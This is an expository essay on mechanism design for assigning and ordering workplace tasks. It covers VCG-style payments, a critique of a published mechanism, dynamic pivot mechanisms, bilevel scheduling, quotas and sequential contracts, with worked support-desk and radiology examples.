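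- A worker who won't get task k+1 wins task k if θₖ < θ̄ₖ. His pay is θ̄ₖ.

The worker with the lowest report wins the last task. M2 neither makes workers honest nor achieves the social optimum, although Dobakhshari and colleagues claim that it does both.

### What goes wrong in M2

The selection rule can pick two winners for the same task. Whoever gets task 1 will also get task 2, so the first condition applies to both J and L. J meets it because 3 + 1 is less than 2 + 5, and L meets it because 2 + 1 is less than 3 + 5. The rule doesn't determine which of them gets the task. Giving both tasks to L has the lowest total cost, 3, against 4 if J does both. M2 can't find this plan because it compares J doing both tasks with L doing the first and J the second, when the real alternative is L doing both. The proof lists that alternative as a case but doesn't compare it with J doing both.

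A worker can increase his pay by lying. Suppose his figure for the first task is 1, and his figure for the second is 1 if he did the first and 2 if he didn't. His rival reports 3 for each task. The worker wins both, and his pay for the first is 3 + 2 − 1 = $4. If he reports 10 instead of 2, he gets 3 + 10 − 1 = $12. Nobody can catch him, because the figure describes how he would have felt about the second task if he had lost the first. The proof doesn't account for this lie because it treats the figures in the payment as fixed, although the firm knows them only from his reports.

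M2 pays the agent twice for the same saving, even if he is honest. Doing the first task makes the second $1 cheaper for him, and he already keeps that dollar when he collects $3 for the second task. M2 also adds a dollar to his pay for the first task.

The payment as printed doesn't depend on the realised misalignment, γ. The worker gets $4 for the first task wherever he puts it, so he keeps $3 if he complies and $4 if he doesn't. According to the proof, his earnings don't vary with γ, but that is true only if the firm subtracts γ from the payment, as it does in M1. The omission is probably a slip, and correcting it would make the worker indifferent, as he was under the original mechanism.

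### Paying for whole assignments

The firm can avoid these faults by applying the VCG principle to the whole division of tasks at once. Each worker reports his cost for every possible share of the tasks in every possible order. The firm chooses the plan with the highest welfare. It then pays each worker the value of the finished work, minus the other workers' costs, minus the highest welfare that the firm and the others could achieve without him.

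J and L can divide their two tasks in four ways:

| Task 1 | Task 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| L | L | 2 + 1 = $3 |
| J | J | 3 + 1 = $4 |
| L | J | 2 + 5 = $7 |
| J | L | 3 + 5 = $8 |

L gets both tasks. Without him, J would do them at a cost of $4, so L is paid $4 in total and keeps $1. If J lied to win both tasks, he would get $3, but complying would cost him $4. L can't raise his pay by inflating his high figure, because the calculation doesn't use it. M2 would pay L 3 + 5 − 1 = $7 for the first task and $5 for the second.

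M1 could reach the same result if the workers thought ahead and could bid below zero. Whoever wins task 1 makes $4 on task 2, so J would bid −$1 for task 1 and L would bid −$2, though neither would be reporting their misalignment honestly. L would win, pay the firm $1 for the first task and collect $5 for the second, so the firm would again pay $4 in total.

As with the runner-up payment for a single agent, the firm has to calculate pay using the value of the order each worker actually follows. If the total cost of delay is the sum of the costs for each email, a worker's pay can depend only on when he finishes his own emails, so he loses nothing when a colleague is late.

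Dividing the tasks can raise welfare and still leave the firm worse off. Suppose again that there are two workers with A's taste, and that the finished work is worth $60 before the cost of delay. Moving an email costs a worker $1 per place. Together they produce welfare of 60 − 18 = $42. One worker alone would do best to give way on the first pair only, which would cause $27 of delay and cost him $2, so welfare would be $31. Each worker therefore adds and receives $11, and the firm keeps $20. If the firm had announced that one worker would get all the tasks, the two would have competed for the job and the firm would have kept $31.

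Adding a third worker with the same preferences makes each worker easier to replace. Three workers can cut the cost of delay to $16, but each adds only $2 to the savings, and the firm keeps $38. All this assumes that the workers' time costs nothing beyond their normal wage.

Finding the best plan can take a lot of computation. There are 120 ways to divide four emails between two workers and put each worker's share in order. For ten emails and three workers, there are about 240 million. To calculate each worker's pay, the firm also has to solve the problem again without him. The problem is much easier in the setting of M2, because a worker's cost for a task depends only on whether he did the one before. The firm can go through the tasks one at a time and, for each worker, keep only the cheapest plan in which he does the latest task.

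### When workers learn as they go

Each worker in M2 can know all his figures before the first auction, although Dobakhshari and colleagues call the information dynamic. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010) point out in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* that a static mechanism can still work when all the private information arrives at the start. Their dynamic mechanism is for agents who learn more along the way.

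In each period, the agents report what they now know, and the planner chooses the best action given what may happen later. Let W be the expected welfare from now on, and W₋ᵢ the same figure without agent i. His *marginal contribution* is Mᵢ = W − W₋ᵢ. The mechanism gives him this amount in instalments. After his costs, he keeps Mᵢ minus the expected value of next period's Mᵢ, which he will receive later. (If the future counts for less than the present, the planner discounts the second term.)

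Suppose the outage would cost J $3 to deal with and L $2. The muddled bug report would cost J $5 and L $6, but whoever handles the outage has an even chance of finding that the report describes the same fault, in which case dealing with the report costs him $1. If L takes the outage, the expected total is 2 + ½×1 + ½×5 = $5, because J takes the bug report if it describes a different fault. If J takes the outage, the expected total is 3 + ½×1 + ½×5 = $6. So L should take it.

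The firm bases L's pay for the outage on his effect on J. L saves J the $3 cost of the outage, but he also takes away J's chance to learn about the bug report, which would have lowered his expected cost for it from $5 to $3. L therefore gets 3 − 2 = $1, which leaves him $1 short after his own cost of $2. If he then finds that the faults match, he gets $5 for a bug report that costs him $1. On average he gains ½×4 − 1 = $1, which equals the value his presence adds.

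L has no reason to lie at either stage. If he pretends the faults match when they don't, he gets $5 for work that costs him $6. If he hides a match, he gives up $4. But if he is honest and unlucky, he ends up $1 worse off.

Bergemann and Välimäki call their guarantee *periodic ex post* incentive compatibility. In each period, an agent does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others have learned so far, provided they are honest in future. He may still regret his report later. He is also willing to stay in the mechanism after every history, because his expected payoff from then on is never negative.

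Many payment schedules would produce the same incentives, since the firm could move payments between periods. Bergemann and Välimäki add the condition that an agent who can no longer affect any decision neither pays nor receives anything. If agents' preferences can vary widely enough, theirs is the only efficient mechanism that meets this condition and keeps agents honest and willing to take part.

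Their own example is also about task order, but the agents own the tasks and compete for a facility that completes one per period. Suppose three tasks are worth $100, $60 and $40, and each period of delay reduces a task's value by 10%. The most valuable task goes first and delays the other two by one period, so its owner pays 10% of what they would have been worth without her, or 0.1 × (60 + 0.9×40) = $9.60. This is less than the $60 she would pay in an auction for a single slot, because the others still get their turn.

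### The cost of planning ahead

*Planning under Uncertainty for Coordinating Infrastructural Maintenance* (Scharpff, Spaan and colleagues, 2013) applies this kind of mechanism to contractors who repair a road network. Each contractor's costs are private, jobs may overrun, and closing two nearby roads at once can cause long traffic jams. The planner has to consider every combination of the contractors' states. If each contractor can be in ten states, three contractors have 1,000 joint states and six have a million. Scharpff and colleagues note that contractors can gain by misreporting their costs unless the plan is optimal, so approximate solutions may not be good enough.

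The planner also needs accurate probabilities. *Dynamic Incentive Mechanisms* (Parkes, Cavallo and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with two hockey tickets, one for sale on Monday and one on Tuesday. A fan who buys on Monday pays $450 because the seller expects a rival on Tuesday who values a ticket at between $300 and $600. If that rival in fact always bids $300, the fan does better to pretend she arrived on Tuesday.

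Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, develop an algorithm for a seller who doesn't know the probabilities and has to learn them from the bidding. The algorithm changes its rules only at the end of increasingly long episodes, so that the market has time to settle after each change. Honest bidding is then only approximately the best policy, and only in the long run, which is too long for a support desk that wants to divide an afternoon's emails.

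A small team would probably find it more practical to divide the tasks again whenever someone learns something important. But if the firm runs a new static auction each time, L may underbid for the outage to get a chance at the easy bug report, just as J did under M1.

### Dividing tasks without money

Many employers can't pay staff for each task. *Reforming Rotations* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) studies child-protection investigators in Michigan, whose agency assigns cases in rotation. Some investigators make better decisions on high-risk cases and others on low-risk ones. The agency can estimate these strengths from past cases, but it doesn't know which cases each investigator finds more burdensome, and it must avoid driving any of them away.

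Their solution is to let each investigator trade cases at two personal exchange rates. Suppose an investigator would get 10 high-risk and 20 low-risk cases under the rotation. She can swap each high-risk case for three low-risk ones, or swap two low-risk cases for one more high-risk case. If a high-risk case is more than three times as burdensome to her as a low-risk one, she ends up with 50 low-risk cases. If it is less than twice as burdensome, she ends up with 20 high-risk cases. In between, she keeps her original cases. The agency sets the rates to steer each investigator towards the cases she handles well, and since she can always refuse to trade, she is never worse off than under the rotation.

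In simulations, the mechanism reduced unnecessary foster placements by up to 14% and reduced the number of children left at home who later suffered maltreatment. It made 26% of investigators better off by at least 10%. A scheme that kept each investigator's number of cases the same while ignoring her preferences produced better decisions overall, but it made 27% of investigators worse off by at least 10%.

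### When a machine can do some of the tasks

The firm may also be able to give some tasks to a machine, whose costs it knows. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) models a firm with two types of task. The firm knows how productive each group of workers is, but not how burdensome each worker finds one type of task compared with the other. Wages are fixed, and the firm can't give any worker a workload he finds heavier than a set limit.

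In this model, a firm can sometimes make more money by giving workers tasks on which it loses money. Suppose a machine handles outages so well that the firm loses $1 on each outage it gives a worker, while it gains $1 on each invoice question. Each worker currently does 10 of each, and the firm must not make any worker worse off. Half of the workers find an outage as burdensome as one invoice question, and the other half find it as burdensome as four. If the firm could tell them apart, it would give each worker in the first group 20 invoice questions and each worker in the second group 50. Since it can't, all the workers would ask for 20 invoice questions, and the firm would make $20 per worker.

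If the firm offers a choice between the current mix and 50 invoice questions, the first group keeps the mix and the second is barely willing to take the 50. The average worker then does 30 invoice questions and 5 outages, so the firm makes $25 per worker. The firm loses money on the outages, but they are worth assigning because they keep people who hate outages from choosing the mix, which is the lighter workload.

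This works only if tastes differ enough. If the second group found an outage just 1.5 times as burdensome as an invoice question, they would accept only 25 invoice questions. The average would fall to 17.5, and the firm would do better to give everyone 20 invoice questions and no outages.

In the same example, the two tasks can become *complements*, so that the firm assigns more of one when the other becomes more valuable. If an invoice question is worth 40 cents, the firm makes $7 per worker with the choice and $8 by giving everyone 20 invoice questions. At 60 cents, it makes $13 with the choice and $12 with only invoice questions. So when invoice questions become more valuable, the firm gives workers more outages as well.

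In Valenzuela-Stookey's main result, the effect of giving more tasks to the machine depends on how similar workers' tastes are. If tastes are similar, having the machine do more of one task makes it easier to get workers to do the other. Every group of workers then generates less surplus for the firm, and no group does more of both tasks. When relative burdens are spread evenly over a range, "similar" means that the highest is at most twice the lowest. If tastes differ widely, some increases in automation have the opposite effects. It is still unknown whether a firm that also chooses how much to automate would see the opposite effects in every case where tastes differ widely.

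The model also predicts that if the firm knew everyone's tastes, it would generally give each worker only one type of task. Because it doesn't, it gives some workers with intermediate tastes a mix, which lets it offer more specialised jobs to people with strong preferences. As machines improve, individual workers specialise more, provided that each period's workload sets the limit for the next and the firm doesn't plan ahead for this. Valenzuela-Stookey finds that firms competing for staff can end up offering the same assignments, so these mixed jobs don't depend on the firm's power over its workers.

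## Steering the order without a contract on the order

A firm can't pay workers to do tasks in a particular order if it can't verify the order, as when it knows only that a contractor finished the work. Its rules may also forbid bonuses, or the tasks may be too small to justify an auction. In any of these cases, it can still influence the order by setting the price of each task, choosing which tasks to hand over, and limiting what the worker may choose.

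### Prices for single tasks

Suppose a freelancer has three tasks, J, K and L, which take 5, 20 and 10 minutes. He will have to leave at some moment in the next hour, with every moment equally likely, and an unfinished task pays nothing. Each minute a task waits lowers his chance of collecting its fee by 1/60. He therefore does best by working in order of pay per minute, highest first, which is Smith's rule with his fees as the weights.

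| Task | Minutes | Old fee | Per minute | New fee | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 5 | $10 | $2.00 | $5 | $1.00 |
| K | 20 | $30 | $1.50 | $30 | $1.50 |
| L | 10 | $12 | $1.20 | $16 | $1.60 |
| Total | 35 | $52 | | $51 | |

Under the old fees he does J, then K, then L. If the firm wants the reverse order, it can switch to the new fees, which cost it a dollar less if he finishes everything.

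The fees steer him only because he doesn't know when he will have to stop. If he is sure to finish all three tasks, he earns $51 in any order and can choose the order he prefers. If he knows he has exactly 20 minutes, he does K for $30, because L and J together would pay only $21.

His preferences can also outweigh a small difference in pay. L pays just 10 cents a minute more than K, so he starts with K if he would give up more than $1 of L's fee to avoid doing L. Fees of $3, $24 and $24 would widen the gaps in pay per minute at the same total cost, but J would then pay only 60 cents a minute, and he might refuse it.

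Even the $5 fee for J may be too low. If the freelancer can earn $1.10 a minute elsewhere, he accepts all three tasks at the old fees but refuses J at $5. The firm has to raise J's fee to $5.50, for a total of $51.50. If he must take all three tasks or none, he decides based on his average earnings, allowing for the chance that he has to leave early. These fall from $31.67 to $30.42, so a freelancer who only just accepted the old fees would turn down the new ones.

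A firm that prices its tasks this way also needs to know how long they take. If L really takes 12 minutes, it pays $1.33 a minute, so K goes first. Medicare, the US public health insurer, has this problem with more than 9,000 services. According to *Why the Medicare physician fee schedule misvalues fee levels*, the committee that recommends the values judges the overall size of each service rather than its time and intensity separately. *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations* cites evidence that the resulting units understate radiologists' time, especially for scans of joints and muscles.

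Bergey, the speaker in Health Imaging's article on cherry-picking, would rather give radiologists credit for the time a case takes and for its complexity. If credit depends on the minutes actually spent, all cases pay the same per minute, so nobody has a financial reason to cherry-pick. But then the firm can't use pay to steer the order, and slow workers earn more per case. Crediting the time such a case normally takes would at least not reward slowness.

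The firm doesn't need to estimate durations if it sets each task's fee in proportion to the cost of a minute's delay. In an earlier example, the outage email cost the firm $6 per minute of delay and took 15 minutes, while the invoice question cost $1 per minute of delay and took 2 minutes. With fees of $12 and $2, the outage pays 80 cents a minute and the invoice $1, so the worker does the invoice first, which is cheaper for the firm. If he can see that the outage will take only 10 minutes, it pays $1.20 a minute and he does it first, which is then the cheaper order. Adding an hourly wage doesn't change the order, so the firm can use the wage to make the job acceptable and the fees to steer the order.

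If the worker has other customers, the firm must also decide which tasks to offer him. In *Make or buy*, a paper on pricing games, a leader can do each job herself at a known cost or offer it to a follower at a price. Suppose a job from 11:00 to 12:00 would cost the firm $70 in-house, and a freelancer already has a $50 offer for an overlapping job from 10:30 to 11:30. The firm has to pay just over $50 to hire him, which saves it almost $20. When all jobs have fixed start and finish times and the follower can do only one at a time, a computer can find the best prices quickly. For some other kinds of follower, even finding prices close to the best is hard.

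### Bonuses that grow with waiting

If new tasks keep arriving, a badly paid one may never get done. A bonus that grows while a task waits can prevent this. If J's fee starts at $5 and rises by 10 cents for each minute J waits, then after half an hour J pays as much per minute of work as L, $1.60.

But a worker who has the queue to himself can profit by waiting. If he is sure to finish all three tasks, he earns $3 more by doing J last than by doing it first. A firm that makes the bonus grow fastest for its most urgent tasks would give him a reason to do those last.

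Competition reduces the problem, because a worker who holds out for a higher fee may lose the task to a colleague. The rising fee then works like an auction in which the first person to accept wins. Each worker still has to guess how long he can safely wait, and Vickrey designed his second-price rule to remove that kind of guesswork.

### Handing tasks over one at a time

A worker who can see only one task at a time cannot choose their order. This gives the firm full control over the order, but the worker may sit idle while he waits for the next task.

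Suppose again that each email takes an hour and delay costs $8, $4, $2 and $1 an hour. Agent A's own order costs the firm $5 more than the best one. If the firm instead hands him the emails one by one, pausing after each, the invoice waits through one pause, the bug report through two and the suggestion through three. Hour-long pauses would cost 4×1 + 2×2 + 1×3 = $11. Handing out the emails this way is therefore worthwhile if each pause is shorter than 5/11 of an hour, or about 27 minutes, before counting A's wages while he is idle. For a worker who would only swap the last two emails, the limit is about 5 minutes.

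The firm could shorten the pauses by always showing the worker two emails, but he can then keep putting off the same one. Agent C, who wants to do everything in reverse, first sees the outage and the invoice, and picks the invoice. The bug report replaces it, and he picks that, then the suggestion. He does the outage last, at an extra cost of $17. The firm would do better to give him the first two emails and hold back the others until he has finished both. He would then reverse each pair, at an extra cost of $5, compared with $23 if he saw all four emails from the start.

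Hiding emails also stops a worker from noticing that two of them describe the same fault. The firm could let him search for related emails and move one forward if he gives a reason.

Some hospitals assign only part of the work automatically. *Automated Assignment Tool May Make Radiologists' Workloads More Equitable* (McKee, 2021) reports on Texas Children's Hospital, where some radiologists felt that colleagues were choosing the quicker scans. Software assigned non-urgent MRI and CT scans to individual radiologists every three minutes during weekday working hours. Urgent scans stayed in a shared pool so that whoever had capacity could take them.

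The average turnaround for urgent scans fell from 83 to 59 minutes, while for non-urgent scans it hardly changed (142 and 144 minutes). The assigned radiologist read 91% of the assigned scans. Hourly output rose for the four least productive radiologists and fell for the four most productive. Urgent scans may have been read faster because nobody could gain any more by racing for an easy non-urgent scan. But the study compared early 2020 with early 2021 without a control group, and other things at the hospital may also have changed.

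Software can also use information that workers lack. At Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a custom-built tool prioritizes scans of patients with an upcoming clinic appointment, according to the radiology society ARRS (2023). Health Imaging's *Analytics-driven worklists speed-up musculoskeletal MRI read times* describes a trial in which each radiologist's list reflected how quickly they read each type of scan compared with the other radiologists. The group's total reading time fell by an average of 29.5 minutes a day, though the trial lasted only a week.

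Sometimes making tasks easier to see is enough. Ridley, in *Unified radiology worklist smooths after-hours workflow*, reports that a team in Philadelphia merged several lists into one and improved turnaround for certain after-hours X-rays by nearly 20%. Radiologists no longer had to switch between lists, and they could see scans they might otherwise have left for later.

### Choosing tasks with the worker's habits in mind

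A firm that knows how a worker orders his tasks can let him choose the order and still influence it through the tasks it gives him. Suppose he always does the quickest email first. If the firm gives him all four emails, he will deal with the invoice and the suggestion, which are quicker, before the 15-minute outage. If it gives him only the outage and the 40-minute bug report, he will deal with the outage first.

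Researchers call this *bilevel scheduling*. A leader makes some of the decisions, and then a follower makes the rest for his own benefit. *Constraint Programming Approach to a Bilevel Scheduling Problem* (Kovács and Kis, 2010) describes a manager who decides which jobs to accept and a workshop foreman who decides their sequence. The manager can't make the foreman respect her deadlines, but she knows he wants to minimise the total delay, with each job weighted by his own priorities.

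| Job | Hours of work | Earliest start | Manager's deadline | Foreman's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | hour 0 | hour 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | hour 0 | none that matters | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | hour 1 | none that matters | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | hour 0 | none that matters | 5 |

If the manager accepts jobs 1 and 2, the foreman does job 2 first, because his total weighted completion time is then 4×2 + 1×3 = 11 rather than 13, and job 1 misses its deadline. She can fix this by giving him more work. Job 3 matters most to him, but he can't start it until hour 1. Job 1 exactly fills the hour before, so if she adds job 3, he does the jobs in the order 1, 3, 2, and job 1 is on time. If she accepts job 4 as well, he uses the free hour for that instead and leaves job 1 until last, so she rejects job 4.

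The plan depends on knowing the foreman's weights, but only roughly. It works as long as his weight for job 3 is above 5. Below that, he would rather start with job 2 and let job 3 wait an hour.

Kovács and Kis also show that both sides can lose when the foreman can't commit to an order. Suppose the manager can accept either two one-hour jobs, due at hours 1 and 2, or a single two-hour job due at hour 2. She prefers the two short jobs. The foreman would too, because they would cost him 7 in the order she needs, while the long job would cost him 20. But once he has the short jobs, he can reduce his cost to 5 by reversing them, which makes one late. She foresees this and gives him the long job, which leaves both of them worse off than if he could have made a binding promise to follow her order.

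When several sequences are equally good for the follower, the manager has to guess which he will choose. In *optimistic* models he picks the one she likes best, and in *pessimistic* models he picks the one that is worst for her. Dobakhshari and colleagues' claim that an indifferent worker will follow the best order depends on the optimistic assumption.

With four emails, the firm can work out what the worker would do with each of the 15 selections, but the problem is usually hard when there are many tasks. A problem is *weakly* NP-hard if the difficulty comes from large numbers, such as very long durations, and *strongly* NP-hard if it remains hard even when the numbers are small.

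| What the leader decides | What the follower does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Which jobs to accept, given that all must be on time | Minimises weighted delay | Weakly NP-hard |
| Which machine gets each job, to minimise delay by her weights | Minimises delay on each machine by his weights | Strongly NP-hard |
| Which jobs to select, so that few important ones are late | Minimises total delay on machines with two speeds | Strongly NP-hard |
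| Which jobs to select, to make his total delay as large as possible | Does the shortest job first on one machine | Easy |

The first two results come from Kis and Kovács (2012), in *On bilevel machine scheduling problems*. They also found that the second problem becomes easy to solve if the follower's weights always lead him to work from the shortest job to the longest, or from the longest to the shortest. It is therefore easier to plan for a worker who always follows one of these orders.

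The third result comes from *Solution of a bilevel optimistic scheduling problem on parallel machines* (Schau, Ploton and colleagues, 2026), which presents exact methods that handle up to 100 jobs on four machines. *Heuristic approaches for solving a bilevel optimistic scheduling problem on parallel machines* (Schau, Della Croce and colleagues, 2026) extends this to 500 jobs and ten machines with approximate methods. The approximate methods keep the follower's sequence optimal for him but may miss the selection that is best for the leader.

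In the last row, the leader is an opponent who wants the follower's best result to be as bad as possible. *Single machine adversarial bilevel scheduling problems* (T'Kindt, Della Croce and Agnetis, 2024) studies this case. A firm could use such a model to find the worst day its worker might face. If all jobs matter equally, the worst selection is the longest jobs. If jobs have different weights, selecting those with the most hours per unit of weight can fall far short of the worst case. In one example, that selection gives a total cost of 23, while another gives 10,078 because it includes a long job with a huge weight.

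### Quotas for early and late slots

Sometimes the firm needs the worker's judgement because only he has read the emails. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) studies a principal who delegates many decisions to a better-informed agent, doesn't know the agent's bias and can't use money to influence the agent. For instance, a school wants better students to get higher grades but doesn't know whether the teacher is too harsh or too generous. It can set how many of each grade the teacher gives and let the teacher decide who gets which.

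At the support desk, the firm could require that exactly 5 of 20 emails get a reply this morning and the rest tomorrow. Suppose an early reply is a $5 burden to the worker, but he gets $3 of satisfaction from it if the email is urgent and $1 if it isn't. Without the requirement, he would answer nothing today. If he must answer five, he loses $2 on each urgent email and $4 on each of the others, so he chooses urgent ones. An overeager worker who wanted to answer everything this morning would choose the same five. Both act as if they shared the firm's aims, which is what Frankel means by *aligned delegation*.

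This works if, for both the worker and the firm, moving a more urgent email from a late slot to an early one is worth at least as much as making the same move with a less urgent email. Economists call this condition *increasing differences*. When it holds, neither side loses if a more urgent email in a late slot is swapped with a less urgent one in an early slot.

Frankel uses a *max-min* argument for fixed numbers, judging each set of rules by how it performs with the worst agent the principal might face.

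1. If the numbers are fixed, every agent fills the slots as the principal would, so it makes no difference to her which agent she gets.
2. Under looser rules, some agents will care almost entirely about how many early slots they use and hardly at all about which emails get them. These agents choose the same mix of slots whatever the emails contain.
3. The principal could have imposed that mix herself and let the agent fill it. He would then use what he knows about the emails in her interest.
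4. The best fixed mix therefore does at least as well in the worst case as any looser rule.

The second step assumes that the principal can't rule out such extreme agents. If she knows, for example, that a worker's only bias is to reply a constant amount too late, she does better to fix his average reply time and let him choose the time of each reply.

Fixed numbers lose some of the benefit of the agent's information, because some days bring more urgent emails than others. In Frankel's example, the right action for each decision is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With N decisions, ranking gives the principal (N − 1)/(N + 1) of what she could gain from the agent's information. That is 60% for four decisions and about 90% for twenty.

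The method fails if the firm wants urgent emails first and the worker wants easy ones first. A worker with two early slots can meet the quota by filling them with the invoice and the suggestion, which are quick, while the outage waits. He values an early slot more when the email is easy, so swapping in the outage would help the firm but make him worse off. A single worker's sequence already imposes a quota of this kind, since only one email can be first and only one can be second, and this doesn't prevent cherry-picking.

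The firm can partly fix this with separate quotas for short and long emails. If it reserves one early slot for a short email and one for a long email, the same worker chooses the invoice over the suggestion and the outage over the bug report. He has no reason to prefer the less urgent of two equally long emails, so even a little concern for the customer leads him to answer the more urgent one first. To set these quotas, the firm needs to know only how long the emails take.

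The firm and the worker can also disagree when he has to assign each email to a slot before he sees the next. Suppose there are two emails, one early slot and one late slot. Each email is equally likely to be trivial, middling or urgent. Both sides gain 10 if a trivial email goes late or an urgent one goes early. The firm gains 9 if a middling email goes late, and the worker gains 9 if it goes early. If they could see both emails at once, they would always agree on the order. But if the first email is middling, the firm would rather put it late and save the early slot, because its total gain then averages 12.3, compared with 6.3 if the email goes early. The worker's averages are the reverse, so he would put it early. Frankel shows that quotas still work in this setting if both sides rank uncertain emails by their expected urgency.

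### Paying only for the result

The firm may see neither the order nor the separate tasks. *Sequential Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2024) studies an agent who tries one action after another, bears the cost of each and sees its result. He can stop whenever he likes and hands over the best result. The principal sees only that result and pays according to its value. A recruiter who interviews several candidates and proposes one is in this position.

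Suppose an engineer at the support desk can deal with the outage in two ways. A workaround costs him $1 of effort, always succeeds and is worth $10 to the firm. A full repair costs him $2 of effort to attempt, succeeds one time in five and is worth $50 if it does. The firm pays him a share α of the value.

His best plan follows the economist Martin Weitzman's rule for such searches. Each action has a *reservation value* z, set so that the action's cost equals the average amount by which its payment exceeds z, counting shortfalls as zero. The agent tries actions from the highest z to the lowest and stops once he has a payment above the next z. For the workaround, 10α − z = 1, so z = 10α − 1. For the repair, (50α − z)/5 = 2, so z = 50α − 10.

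| Engineer's share | z for the workaround | z for the repair | What he does | Firm keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.00 | $0.00 | workaround only | $8.00 |
| 23% | $1.30 | $1.50 | repair first, workaround if it fails | $13.86 |
| 30% | $2.00 | $5.00 | repair first, workaround if it fails | $12.60 |

Once his share passes 22.5%, the agent tries the repair first, even though the firm never observes what he tried. Raising the share further just gives money away. So to find the best share, the firm only has to check the points where the agent's plan changes. Ezra and colleagues prove that there are few enough of these for a computer to check them all quickly if the actions succeed or fail independently. If the outcomes are correlated, even getting within a constant factor of the best contract is NP-hard.

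A simple share can also be far worse than the best contract of any kind, and the gap can grow in proportion to the number of actions. The principal can do better by letting the pay depend on which action produced the result. *Designing Exploration Contracts* (Hoefer, Schecker and Schewior, 2024) shows that she then does as well as if she had searched herself, as long as the agent cares only about money and his costs.

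In the example, the principal would pay $10 for a successful repair and $1 for the workaround, and keep $15.20 on average. But these payments only just cover the engineer's costs, so he is indifferent, and the result again relies on him doing what she wants. If she pays $11 and $1.10 instead, he strictly prefers to try the repair first, and she still keeps $14.92 on average.

Some projects need several results at once. *Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids* (Pashkovich, Skitsko and Xing, 2026) studies an agent who surveys investments one by one and then hands over the best permitted set. If the rules only limit how many he can pick from each group, a computer can quickly find the best share of the reward to pay him. For other kinds of rules, such as those describing connections in a network, no fast method is known.

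All these models assume that the principal knows the agent's costs and that the agent doesn't enjoy one action more than another. An engineer who enjoys difficult repairs might try the repair first at 20%, while one who dreads them might not try it first at 30%.

### What a measured order leaves out

If the firm can measure the order but not the quality of the replies, it may be better not to pay for the order at all. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an agent who divides his attention among several duties, only some of which the principal can measure. In the paper's main case, the agent's burden depends only on the total attention he gives, so he doesn't care how he divides it.

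Suppose a worker will give his emails an hour's attention for a fixed wage, and will split it between writing carefully and keeping to the firm's order as the firm asks. If the firm then pays even a little extra for keeping to the order, he gains by moving all his attention from the writing to the order. If careless replies are worthless, the firm gets nothing of value from them. A fixed wage is then the best contract, even though the firm can measure the order perfectly and the worker responds strongly to pay.

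Real workers usually care somewhat about quality, so the shift will be less drastic. In general, the harder one duty is to measure, the less the firm should pay for others that compete with it for attention.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. The firm can make competing activities less attractive instead of rewarding the one it wants, for instance by restricting what workers may do on company time. It can also give the duties that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. At the support desk, one worker could answer routine questions in a set order for a bonus, while a colleague handled bug reports on a fixed wage.

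Workers may also change the record instead of their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. A support worker does something similar if he sends a one-line reply to the outage so that the task counts as started, but hasn't begun to work on it.

The firm can look for both problems by comparing its logs from before and after it starts paying for the order, ideally alongside logs for a group of workers whose pay hasn't changed.

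| | Real improvement | Less care | Nominal starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which work begins | closer to the firm's | closer to the firm's | closer to the firm's |
| Order in which emails are finished | closer to the firm's | closer to the firm's | little change |
| Working time per email | little change | shorter | very short first session, then a long gap |
| Emails open at the same time | little change | little change | more |
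| Customers who write back about the same problem | little change | more | little change |

A worker often has to wait for the customer to answer, so the firm should count a gap only when the next step was the worker's.

Time stamps also contain ordinary errors, such as a file left open over lunch. Sexauer and Bestler (2022), in *Time Is Money*, calculated reporting times for 108,310 radiology scans from such records. They used a simulation to remove about 2% of the scans as outliers, and had two radiologists time another 329 reports directly for comparison. A support desk could check its own records in the same way, but it should look at the outliers before removing them, because they would include a ten-second first reply to an outage.
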